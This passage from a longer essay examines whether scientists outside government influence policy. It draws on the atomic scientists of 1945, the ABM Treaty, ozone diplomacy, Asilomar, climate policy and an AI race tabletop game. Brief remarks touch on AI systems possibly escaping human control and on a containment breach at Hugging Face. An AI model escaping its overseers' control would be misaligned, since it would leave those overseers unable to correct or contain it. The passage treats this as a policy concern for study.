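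Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. On 21 June the Interim Committee re-examined its own earlier conclusion and reaffirmed it, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. Stimson and his advisers, including Oppenheimer, had found the report's recommendations unpersuasive, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011).

By then the four members of the scientific panel had given their own advice. The committee had asked them to look for a harmless demonstration that might induce Japan to surrender. Ord reports that they considered many suggestions and reluctantly concluded that none would work, which left military use. In their letter of 16 June (*Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons*, Famous Trials, 1945), they acknowledged an obligation to help save American lives in the war against Japan. They also recommended that, before the weapon was used, Russia,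 France and China be told it might soon be ready and be invited to suggest ways to cooperate.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the panel instrumental in determining how the United States used the bomb, which may overstate its influence. The committee had decided on military use two weeks before the panel endorsed it in its letter. The panel had much less success with its new request, that the Soviets be told about the bomb. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman avoided telling them clearly. The four may have swayed the committee in earlier conversations, but their letter is weak evidence of that.

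In a last attempt on 17 July, Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb before telling Japan the full terms of surrender and giving it a chance to accept them. They also asked him to weigh the danger of starting an arms race. Ord writes that the petition never reached the president, and Burja and Lerangis think this is likely. The number of signatures is a poor measure of opinion within the project, because Groves allowed workers to know only what their own jobs required. Many did not know they were making a bomb, as the Nuclear Museum points out, so they could hardly sign a petition about it. Groves later searched for evidence of wrongdoing that he could use against Szilard. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

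### Two requests that did better

Szilard's best-known success was a letter to Roosevelt that he drafted and Einstein signed in 1939. It warned that Germany might be working on atomic bombs and asked for money to speed up American research. Alexander Sachs, a friend of the president, delivered it that October. Roosevelt immediately set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Leo Szilard* traces the Manhattan Project back to the letter.

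Progress was slow at first. The uranium committee authorised $6,000 and took months to pay it out. Its army member told Szilard that it took two wars to find out whether a weapon was any good. Szilard had also suggested that the president appoint a liaison between the government and the physicists, with himself in mind, but nothing came of it. In 1941 British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible by the end of 1943. Lyman Briggs, the committee's chairman, filed their report without showing it to his own scientists, and the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. After Bush received the report through official channels, he took the matter to Roosevelt, who approved a vastly larger programme in a single meeting. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the last three.

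Bush owed his position to his political skill. In 1940 he sought support in the military, Congress and the administration for a new weapons research organisation that would report directly to the president. He won over Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, who took him to see the president, and Roosevelt approved the plan in under ten minutes. Bush admitted in his memoirs that critics were right to call this an end run around established channels. But he did not let others do the same, and when Lawrence pressed him about fission, Bush told him to complain through internal channels or be "utterly on the outside". Later, because Roosevelt wanted to keep the scientists out of policy, Bush instructed them not even to discuss it.

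Civilian control of atomic energy is a clearer victory for outsiders. In October 1945 Congress received the May-Johnson bill, an army-backed proposal that would have left atomic energy under military control. The scientists could now speak in public because Hiroshima had revealed the bomb's existence. Between October and December some thirty of them lobbied in Washington, while others gave interviews and radio talks. Szilard campaigned in the press and in Congress. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put civilians in charge, though not scientists. Groves was angry enough to speculate that Szilard had written it.

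On the five-step scale this is a binding rule, and the scientists who campaigned for it had no vote on it. An opponent's suspicion does not establish how much the scientists contributed, and legislators may have had other reasons for keeping generals out of a new industry. But newspapers had reported in February 1946 that Soviet spies were after atomic secrets, which increased support for the May-Johnson bill. The civilian side still won, so the scientists' lobbying probably made some difference.

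### How international control failed

The scientists' larger aim got further than the Hyde Park agreement suggests. In September 1944, the month of that agreement, Bush and his deputy, the chemist James Conant, advised Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. They recommended a free flow of scientific information and inspections by an international body. In November 1945 Bush sent Byrnes a staged plan that would end with the United States giving up its atomic weapons. Byrnes, who had been cold to Szilard, adopted a modified version in December. He had found that having the bomb was not helping him negotiate with the Soviets.

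In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a federal power agency. They turned to a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer. He first had to teach the others how atomic energy worked, and then took the lead in drafting the plan. The consultants thought that inspectors alone could not stop a country from cheating. They proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own all uranium mines, refine the fuel, and carry out every activity with a military application. Individual countries could still run power stations. The agency would spread its plants across several countries so that no country would gain too much if the arrangement broke down.

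Oppenheimer's draft had a technical weakness. It relied on "denaturing", which meant adding another isotope (a variant of the same element) to reactor fuel so that the fuel could still produce power but not explode. The draft acknowledged that a country with enough skill might undo this. Other scientists and Groves soon called the idea impractical, and no one has made it work since.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a plan at the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for Acheson and Lilienthal's proposals, and he changed them. His version returned mining and refining to private industry. It demanded swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and would have abolished the Security Council veto in atomic matters. It also required the Soviets to open their resources to a survey at the outset, while the Americans would give up almost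 nothing until later. The scientists disliked his appointment, but they had not expected it and had no effective response.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered in June 1946 with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons, which only the United States then had, within three months of the treaty taking effect. The veto would stay, and each country would set its own penalties. In December ten countries voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the others took the abstentions as a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union had continued their weapons programmes throughout, and the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949.

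### Where the argument is weak

Few of the atomic scientists had all four advantages that Burja and Lerangis list. Szilard never got to see Truman, and he irritated many of the people he did meet. The historian Bernstein (1987) writes that he could arouse "annoyance and anger". His petition never reached the president, so it cannot show how presidents respond to good arguments. Bohr had prestige and access, but his proposal did not specify how anyone would verify compliance or what would happen to existing weapons. Bush and Conant are the best evidence for the thesis. Both belonged to the small group Roosevelt had promised to consult on atomic policy, and they knew how Washington worked. Yet they were recommending international inspections in the same month that Roosevelt and Churchill ruled out international control.

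The scientists also disagreed with one another, so it is misleading to claim that decision-makers ignored them as a group. Franck's committee and the scientific panel gave opposite advice about Japan within a week. Edward Teller, who had helped Szilard in 1939, suggested in July 1945 that using a bomb in war might frighten people into keeping the peace. No president could have followed all of this advice. And if the Interim Committee took up the question again after Franck's report arrived, it did not ignore him.

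A more basic objection is that knowing how to build a weapon does not qualify anyone to decide how to use it. Franck's committee partly conceded this. In the preamble to FAS's *The "Franck Report"* (1945), its members wrote that they did not "presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". They could not use physics to predict whether a demonstration would make the Japanese government surrender, but it was highly relevant to how soon another country could build a bomb, and on that question the scientists were right. General Groves persuaded Truman that the American monopoly would last a long time, and used secrecy rules to silence those who disagreed. It lasted four years, as Bush and Conant had warned it might. Ord, who thinks much of the best thinking about atomic policy came from the scientists, calls shutting them out "a large mistake". The objection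 therefore justifies Stimson in not deferring to Franck about Japan, but it does not excuse anyone for disregarding the scientists' forecast about other countries' bombs.

Szilard might have met Roosevelt had the president lived a little longer, but there is little reason to think the meeting would have changed policy. Roosevelt had already rejected Bohr's idea at Hyde Park, and the historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, believe that Truman began his presidency more inclined to cooperate with the Soviets than Roosevelt had been at the end of his. Even if Roosevelt's death was bad luck for Szilard, it supports Burja and Lerangis's argument, because an adviser whose plan can collapse when one man dies does not affect decisions reliably.

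The failure of international control supports them much less strongly. Zaidi and Dafoe judge it "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. The two governments mistrusted each other, their interests conflicted in many parts of the world, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. If these causes ruled out agreement whatever advice Truman received, he could not have secured it either. M would then be close to zero for both the president and the physicists, so the case cannot show that a decision-maker has something an adviser lacks.

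The atomic scientists' experience also may not apply to advisers in general. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the period amounts to a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. Burja and Lerangis could reply that if Bohr and Einstein could not sway a government about the bomb, less eminent experts have little hope. But war and secrecy made persuasion unusually hard. Before August 1945 the scientists could not appeal to voters, newspapers or most of Congress, and their clearest failures date from those years. Once they could, they helped shape a statute, and the government adopted international control as official policy, partly because public pressure had pushed Truman to endorse the principle.

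Risk-focused scientists today are in some ways better placed than the atomic scientists were, because they can publish their warnings and AI is much less secret than the bomb was. They are worse placed in other ways. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies lead the development of AI, that its risks are harder to grasp than an explosion, and that it is already worth a great deal of money. A president could have ordered a halt to the Manhattan Project, but no single official could halt AI development, so it is less clear today who "the decision-maker" would be.

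### Which version survives

In *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, a review named after the study, Langosco (2022) distinguishes a strong thesis from a weak one. The strong thesis is the conclusion in step 5. The weak thesis is that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they are trying to change. Langosco accepts the weak thesis but is not fully convinced of the strong one.

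The strong thesis holds only if "reliably" means "without fail", and by that standard decision-makers fall short too. Truman ignored a secret wartime agreement on atomic cooperation that Roosevelt had made with Churchill. Acheson and Lilienthal lost control of their plan to Baruch, whose own plan was stopped by a Soviet veto. It is not even obvious who decided to bomb Japan. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2026) lists among his publications an article whose title begins "Truman Never Ordered the Use of the Atomic Bombs". If "reliably" means "often enough", which is the more useful reading, civilian control counts against the thesis. So does Bush, who got Roosevelt to commit to a bomb programme that only Roosevelt could authorise. American arms control experts had even more success in the 1960s and 1970s. The thesis might also be tested on people who worry about AI and run the companies that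 build it, since they do make the decisions.

Burja and Lerangis also consider only particular decisions, so they miss slower effects. After the war Szilard helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met. The political scientist John Mark Hansen credits the atomic scientists with helping to keep nuclear weapons from being used in war again. That is hard to prove, because governments had other reasons to hold back, above all the fear of retaliation. If it is even partly true, the scientists had more effect on the following decades than on the summer of 1945.

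The weak thesis has much better support. Szilard and Bush both went around official channels to reach Roosevelt, but Bush had first found out whose agreement he needed, and he had an organisation ready to staff. Szilard expected Washington to work like physics, where a newcomer with a good idea could walk up to Einstein. He got better results after the war, when he had learned to organise other scientists and to lobby. Understanding an institution does not guarantee influence over it, as Bush and Conant discovered in 1944, and people inside can keep outsiders from understanding it. Szilard complained to Byrnes that he and his associates did not know enough about the government's plans for the bomb. Franck's committee started work only after the Interim Committee had reached its conclusion, and hearing of the question a month earlier might have helped its members more than writing a better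 report.

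## When expert communities have obtained the policy they sought

Scientists did better in the decades after the war. American arms control specialists shaped a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1972, molecular biologists restrained their own experiments in 1974 and 1975, and atmospheric chemists helped persuade governments to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A concept from political science helps to explain these cases. Peter Haas, in his *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

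- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would have which results;
- standards for testing and weighing knowledge in their field;
- a policy enterprise, meaning practices that they direct at the problem because they think people will be better off.

An expert community has both a common way of testing claims and a shared policy goal. This distinguishes it from a research field, such as chemists who agree on how a gas reacts but want nothing from government, and from an interest group, such as campaigners who want the same law but have no common way of testing claims.

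Haas describes a mechanism with three parts, which he calls uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. Officials face a problem whose consequences they cannot estimate, often after a shock has upset their routines. They turn to specialists, who offer an interpretation of how the relevant processes work and what each option would probably lead to. Officials may use this interpretation to work out their country's interests. Members of the expert community then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where they can keep the policy going after public attention moves on.

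Haas does not claim that experts usually get the policy they want. He concedes that earlier studies of science advice had found only slight and passing influence, and that politicians tend to decide on political grounds when experts split into factions. In the special issue, John Ikenberry studied the economists behind the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War. Haas concludes from that study that expert agreement could decide only matters "removed from the political whirl".

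### The arms controllers and the 1972 treaty

Some American strategists argued that anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, could make nuclear war more likely. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one builds a defence that can stop 200. In a full attack, 800 missiles would still get through. But if the country with the defence strikes first and leaves the other with only 150 missiles, it can stop them all. This gives it a reason to strike first in a crisis, and gives the other country a reason to build more missiles.

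Emanuel Adler, in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), argues that an American epistemic community developed this way of thinking, the American government chose it as the basis for negotiations, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. The community included the economist Thomas Schelling and the engineer Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner had been staff director of a government study of defence against nuclear attack, which convinced him that nobody could really protect the American people in a global nuclear war. He joined the President's Science Advisory Committee and later became John F. Kennedy's science adviser, so he fits the third part of Haas's mechanism.

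Adler describes the arms controllers as several factions with common ground against rivals, and most senior officers found their theories "odd". Leo Szilard, who had failed to reach Truman in 1945, stayed outside government and the main research institutes. But Adler credits him with foreseeing the nuclear stalemate about a decade before arms control ideas became prominent, and with being among the first to oppose ABM systems. His influence was indirect, through people who had some effect on decisions. He died in 1964, eight years before the ABM Treaty.

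In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the case against missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it. Five years later the two countries signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites. One explanation for the change is that the American argument against missile defence had spread to the Soviets. Another is that the United States had started building its own system, which gave the Soviets reason to fear falling behind. President Nixon, in turn, had reason to trade the system away because it had survived in the Senate only on a tied vote.

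These motives explain why both governments would accept limits, but they explain less well why each also promised not to defend its territory as a whole. That promise makes most sense if one believes that a good defence is dangerous. So the community probably influenced the treaty's content, even if it did little to persuade the two sides to negotiate. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew because it wanted defences against smaller nuclear powers.

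### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in *Nature* that chlorine from CFCs could destroy stratospheric ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses continued.

Officials could hardly check the science for themselves. Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) mentions at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 photochemical processes in the stratosphere, and most models included about 150 of these or fewer. The models projected ozone levels a century ahead, and the results depended heavily on assumptions. Raising the assumed growth in emissions from 1.2 to 2.5 per cent a year increased the projected harm to public health by 90 per cent.

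In May 1985 British scientists reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. This was a month before the Harvard scientist Michael McElroy told Congress there was "no longer reason to doubt" that industrial gases were largely responsible for the Antarctic losses. The protocol was therefore both precautionary and binding. Ninety-three countries agreed in 1990 to go further and ban the chemicals.

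Haas, who interviewed more than 35 people for his study, concludes that the community affected the timing and strictness of the rules, partly by persuading individuals and partly by taking over the channels through which governments made decisions. He considers its influence on the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, its most important success, because this changed the situation that every other government and company faced.

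One problem for this argument is that the expert community's membership list includes government officials. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart that follows Haas, lists Molina and Rowland alongside the State Department officials John Negroponte and Richard Benedick, who was the chief American negotiator. If an official joins the community by agreeing with it, its influence over government is partly true by definition. Stephen Andersen is a better example because he held his convictions before he joined the government. According to Andersen and Sherman, he was a professor and environmental activist before he became a senior manager at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). While there, he was founding co-chair of the protocol's technology and economics panel.

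Companies also mattered more than Haas's concept suggests. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, points out that ozone depletion could be addressed with technology, so the firms that could supply it were central. He objects to the usual account, in which regulators set a standard and companies adapt. DuPont could expect to sell substitutes for CFCs, so a worldwide ban would hurt it less than a firm that had none. But DuPont had let its research on substitutes lapse in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely. The substitutes therefore helped bring about the policy but also resulted partly from it.

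### The biologists at Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment until someone had assessed the dangers, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

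About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and others were biological, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grant, so on the five-step scale they count as a binding rule for anyone who depended on NIH money. Companies followed them only voluntarily.

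The biologists ran the laboratories, so they could start the pause by declining to do the experiments, without having to persuade a president. Burja and Lerangis could therefore count Asilomar as support for their thesis that only decision-makers reliably affect decisions. The scientists also had an interest in acting first. When members of Congress proposed laws on recombinant DNA in 1977, many biologists lobbied against them, and none passed. The Asilomar meeting had dealt mainly with laboratory safety and largely set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, as experiments proved safer than people had feared.

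### Why climate scientists have had less success

Climate scientists meet Haas's definition at least as well as the ozone chemists did. They have a strong consensus, shared methods and a United Nations panel that has reported to governments since 1990. But the restraints they obtained came late and were mostly weak. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set emission limits only for rich countries. The United States never ratified it, and several countries that did missed their targets. Global greenhouse gas emissions are higher now than in 1997.

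The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), attributes the difference to what each agreement offered the United States. To summarize his argument, let c be the cost to a country of making the required cuts, b the benefit to that country if it cuts alone, and B the benefit to it if every party cuts.

- If b > c, the country gains by acting alone.
- If b < c < B, the country gains from a binding agreement but would do better still if the others cut and it did not. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
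- If B < c, the country loses even when everyone complies.

Sunstein argues that ozone was a case of the first kind for the United States, because Americans had so much to lose from ultraviolet radiation that the cuts would have been worth making even if no other country had joined in. Kyoto was a case of the third kind, according to figures from some of the most influential analyses at the time. He does not endorse those figures, and he thinks a better climate agreement would be in the world's interest. In a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, the commentator Daniel Magraw objected that the comparison understates the differences between the two problems and that cost-benefit analysis is not a reliable method.

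Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) argues that because substitutes for CFCs were available or likely, rich countries could afford to pay developing countries not to build new industries around CFCs. By contrast, the likely victims of climate change are relatively poor and cannot pay rich emitters to stop.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol mainly to protect the ozone layer, but it has also protected the climate because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) credits the treaty with delaying climate tipping points by phasing out CFCs.

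### Did governments only take the advice that suited them?

Sunstein's explanation is one version of a general objection to Haas, which is that leaders accept technical advice when it serves ends they already have or helps them build a coalition, and ignore it otherwise. On this view, the ozone chemists were lucky to ask for something governments wanted, unlike the physicists in 1945 and the climate scientists. Haas acknowledges that much political writing takes this view. He replies that leaders facing uncertainty may not know which course is in their own interest, especially after a shock, and that experts who are delegated a task may keep it after the crisis ends.

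The ozone case partly supports his reply, because scientists supplied some of the reasons that Sunstein treats as the government's own. Sunstein himself cites research that found that the main justification for American policy was the projected risk to Americans' health, and those projections came from atmospheric scientists. Before 1974 no government knew it had any interest in cutting CFCs. Even in 1987 members of the Reagan administration disagreed about what American interests were, and the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested relying on hats and sunglasses.

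But discovering a danger is different from getting a policy adopted. Dahl's M can be used to make two comparisons. The first is with a world in which nobody discovered what CFCs do to ozone. The chance of a treaty in 1987 would then have been close to zero, so the discovery made an enormous difference. The second is with a world in which scientists published the discovery but did not lobby or take office. Governments might still have agreed to cuts, perhaps later and smaller ones. Only this second comparison measures what the community achieved by lobbying and taking office, and Haas's claim about timing and strictness is suitably modest. The second comparison also matters more for risk-focused scientists, since they have already published their warnings.

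Evidence could show whether experts influenced a policy or governments took their advice because it was convenient. Studies in Haas's special issue compared policymakers' beliefs over time, and compared countries where experts were active with countries where they were not. In the ozone case, British scientists had found the Antarctic losses, yet their government resisted strict controls until after the Montreal Protocol and then changed course under Margaret Thatcher. Haas's supporters can argue that British scientists had weaker links with officials than American scientists had. But national interest would predict the same delay, because Britain had a large CFC producer, ICI, with its own reasons to want more time.

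A country with a strong industry and equally strong expert advice would be a better test, because the two explanations predict different policies there. Dated memos would also help, especially if they showed that ministers changed their position after a scientific briefing and before their industry did. The policy would also be hard to attribute to existing interests if ministers adopted technical details that no company or voter had asked for.

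Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that most research on epistemic communities has focused on scientists and on single cases. Researchers who choose a case because the experts got the policy they wanted will find a community that seems to explain the outcome. Studying climate policy helps correct for this bias, because a similar community has mostly failed to get the policies it sought.

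### Which conditions frontier AI meets

The table compares the four cases on seven conditions that might explain their outcomes. The entries are rough judgements, and four cases are too few to calculate how much each of the seven conditions mattered.

| Condition | ABM Treaty | Ozone | Asilomar | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert consensus | Partial, with organised rivals | Strong on the chemistry, weaker on the amount of damage | Strong on caution, weak on the size of the risk | Very strong |
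| Visible harm | None from missile defences | Antarctic losses, with the cause still in doubt at signing | None | Gradual at first, now plain |
| Cost to industry | Lost defence contracts | Moderate | Small, mostly delay | Very high |
| Available substitute | Deterrence by retaliation | Some ready, others in development | Weakened bacteria and safer laboratories | Expensive in 1997, much cheaper now |
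| Actors to bind | Two governments | A few large producers, then almost all countries | A small research field | Almost all countries and industries |
| Experts in office | Presidential science advisers | State Department, NASA and EPA | NIH and the laboratories themselves | Many advisers, with little control over energy policy |
| Ease of verification | Good, since satellites could see large radars | Fairly good, since few firms made CFCs | Moderate, through grants and local committees | Fair for fuel use, with weak penalties |

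Frontier AI partly meets the condition of expert consensus. Researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe, though many support testing and incident reports. The arms controllers succeeded without full agreement, so AI researchers may not need it either. A more serious weakness is in Haas's third feature, shared standards for testing knowledge. There is no agreed test for whether a future AI system would escape human control, whereas scientists could settle the argument about Antarctic ozone by flying instruments into the ozone hole.

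The AI case also has some visible harm. The Hugging Face break-in was plain to see, but the damage was tiny compared with what the scientists warn about. By contrast, the ozone losses over Antarctica were the harm scientists had predicted, already under way.

The cost of regulation to industry makes AI much closer to climate change than to ozone depletion. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, whereas building the most capable models is the core business of OpenAI and Anthropic. A pause would also leave those companies with no ready substitute to sell. Demands for safer methods are easier for them to accept, because a company that contains and tests its models properly can keep selling them, much as biologists continued their experiments with weakened bacteria. But after the Hugging Face break-in, nobody can assume that the containment works.

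The most favourable condition is the small number of actors that a policy would have to bind. Only a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, can train frontier models, so the problem looks more like ozone in 1987 than like climate change. This may not last, because training a model of any given ability gets cheaper over time and some developers publish their models for anyone to use. The condition that experts hold office is partly met, since governments have set up AI institutes and panels, though most of these can only advise.

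The prospects for verifying an AI agreement are mixed. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of nuclear cooperation between great powers, found that cooperation is more likely to develop and last when cheating is hard to conceal, when policymakers have long time horizons, and when they don't think relative material gains matter. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity and so many specialised chips. But an inspector outside the building cannot tell what the chips are computing, and satellite images cannot reveal a better algorithm. American and Chinese officials also care a great deal about who is ahead, a concern that the study found makes nuclear cooperation less likely.

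Which of Sunstein's three cases officials think they face still depends heavily on how much they believe a rule would reduce the danger. Suppose a safety rule costs a country $100 billion, a catastrophe would cost it $50 trillion, and the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points if the country acts alone and by 1 point if every country adopts it. Then the benefit of acting alone, b, is $50 billion and the benefit of acting together, B, is $500 billion, so the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If officials think the rule is only a tenth as effective, B falls to $50 billion and they should refuse even a treaty that everyone obeys. If they think it is ten times as effective, b rises to $500 billion and they should adopt the rule alone. These figures are invented, but experts' estimates of the danger differ by more than a factor of ten. Two governments with identical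 interests could therefore listen to different scientists and reach opposite conclusions about the same rule.

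## What 43 games of Intelligence Rising showed

Each historical case happened only once, so we can't see how the ozone negotiations would have gone without the chemists, or how Szilard would have fared with a more patient listener than Byrnes. But people can repeat a game with different players and see what recurs. Intelligence Rising is a facilitated tabletop role-play in which participants make decisions for governments and companies during a race to build advanced AI. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in 43 games. They also commented on players in earlier versions who, much like risk-focused scientists, had views about AI but controlled neither a frontier laboratory nor a government.

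### How the game works

Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, conceived the game after taking part in a three-person role-play in Oxford in 2017 about the future of AI. The role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. In the first versions of the game, players chose whatever roles and actions they liked, and a facilitator decided what those actions achieved. From 2019 the designers added fixed teams and rules.

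The structured game has four teams. Two play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, one American (Alphabet or Microsoft) and one Chinese (Tencent or Baidu). Each turn stands for two years. The teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator resolves all the moves together. A team makes two kinds of decision each turn:

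- It chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, such as a law, a treaty offer, a recruitment drive or a cyberattack.
- It divides its AI research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which advances open the way to which others.

Each team has a budget and scores for soft power (reputation and persuasion), hard power (military force) and cyber power (hacking and defence against it). The facilitator uses these scores to decide how likely an action is to work. Teams may keep actions and research secret, although at least one of a team's two actions must be public, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of briefing slides for players.

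The highest technology in the technology tree is radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Under the rules in the slides, a team wins if it develops such a system safely, or if one of its scores stays at least three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if a measure called global stability falls to zero, or if any team develops radically transformative AI without enough safety measures.

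A dice roll usually determines whether the final system is safe, and earlier safety research improves the odds. If several teams deploy on the last turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system means a bad ending for all of them. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending would be 80% with one system, 64% with two, and about 51% with three.

### One turn, as an illustration

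The following invented example shows how the rules work together. It is the third turn, and global stability is 6 out of 10.

Alphabet's players publicly announce a joint safety institute with the American government and secretly use their second action to poach researchers from Tencent. They put five of their six units of research capacity into a more advanced language model and one into safety. The American team passes a law against AI disinformation, a problem caused by a product from the previous turn, and spends its other action on the coming presidential election. China's players publicly propose treaty talks and secretly send hackers to copy Alphabet's research. Tencent develops a product that will bring in money.

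The facilitator now rolls six-sided dice, on which a 5 or a 6 is a success. If China's cyber power gives it three dice and one success is enough, its chance of stealing the research is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. Alphabet rolls five dice for its language model, one for each unit of research capacity, and on the same assumption has an 87% chance. Both succeed. Alphabet's new model automates a good deal of office work, unemployment rises, and global stability drops to 5. The American team, which has just legislated on disinformation, now has to deal with job losses. Only the Chinese team and the facilitator know that Alphabet has lost its lead.

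A game lasts four to six turns and covers roughly a decade, in which each government gets eight to twelve policy actions. The designers limited the number to make attention scarce.

### How the facilitators studied it

The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and totalled almost 200 hours of play. Avin facilitated 20 of them, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, including some they ran together. The three drew lessons from the games through a structured elicitation, a set procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements. Alexander Saeri, the study's fourth author, led the elicitation and had not facilitated any of the games.

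Saeri first gave each facilitator the written records of their own games. Each facilitator then separately listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views. Finally, the three facilitators met and grouped their answers.

The facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, but they did so for only 17 of the 43. They also wrote client reports for about a quarter of the games. For many of the rest they had to rely on memory, sometimes of games played several years earlier. The results are therefore three experienced people's judgements of what tended to happen, and most are stated with "often" or "usually" instead of a count. A claim that no team ever did something is probably more reliable, because a facilitator would likely remember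 an exception.

### Players without a laboratory or a government

The study's closest parallel to risk-focused scientists comes from the free-form period before the 43 games and appears only in a footnote. The designers were experimenting with other kinds of team, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams with neither the capacity for advanced AI research nor the authority to govern it had very few actions available and tended not to affect the outcome much. In Dahl's terms, their M was close to zero.

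*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes those early games in more detail. There were more than 30, with 3 to 70 participants, and the roles included academics, independent research organisations, advocacy groups and think tanks. But the outcome of an action depended heavily on the facilitator's own "world model", so a think tank's report would not sway a minister if the facilitator believed it wouldn't. In the same paper, the designers wrote that the free-form games varied so much that it was difficult to identify any patterns in them. The later footnote gives no number of games, so it is best read as the designers' impression, though they had watched more of these games than anyone else.

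The structured game has no team of academics or campaigners. The designers had concluded that such teams would probably matter little, and a four-team game is easier to run. The 43 games therefore cannot confirm the footnote. They show what happens among governments and large companies when nobody outside them can act. Gruetzemacher and colleagues caution that the preferences of other groups do matter and that a larger exercise should include many more of these groups. One player published a variant, *AGI development role-playing game*, which adds the "AI Alignment Community" as a team with its own goals, resources and weaknesses. The post sets out the rules but reports no results.

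A game that covers about a decade may also be too short to show how ideas spread. The American arms controllers worked out their case against missile defences years before either government accepted it, and by then some of them were advising presidents.

The structured game did include some scientists. In its first version, from 2019, each company team had a chief executive and a head of its AI laboratory, and Avin and colleagues saw stable alliances form between the heads of rival laboratories. A laboratory head could decide how to assign research capacity, just as the biologists at Asilomar could decline to do experiments. So the footnote shows only that players who controlled nothing could do little by talking, not that scientists as such are powerless.

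Players on government teams often struggled to think of regulations that would work, and the facilitators took this as a reason for governments to seek expert advice early. In Kingdon's terms, the politicians in the game had too few ready proposals, which scientists can supply without any power of their own.

### What players who knew the risk did

Few of the groups consisted of people who had never heard of AI risk, who might be expected to race. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or AI governance or were training to. In at least 10 games, more than half of the participants worked in these fields, and in 15 others, more than half were training to. Another 14 games had at least a couple of people who were doing one or the other. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of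 doing good and tend to worry a lot about AI.

The company teams spent much of their negotiating time persuading both governments, including their rival's, that safety was important. Yet companies that were aiming for radically transformative AI either ignored safety until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. Deception was common in most games. In one example from the study, Microsoft's players sign a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until all the safety research is done, then secretly continue advancing them.

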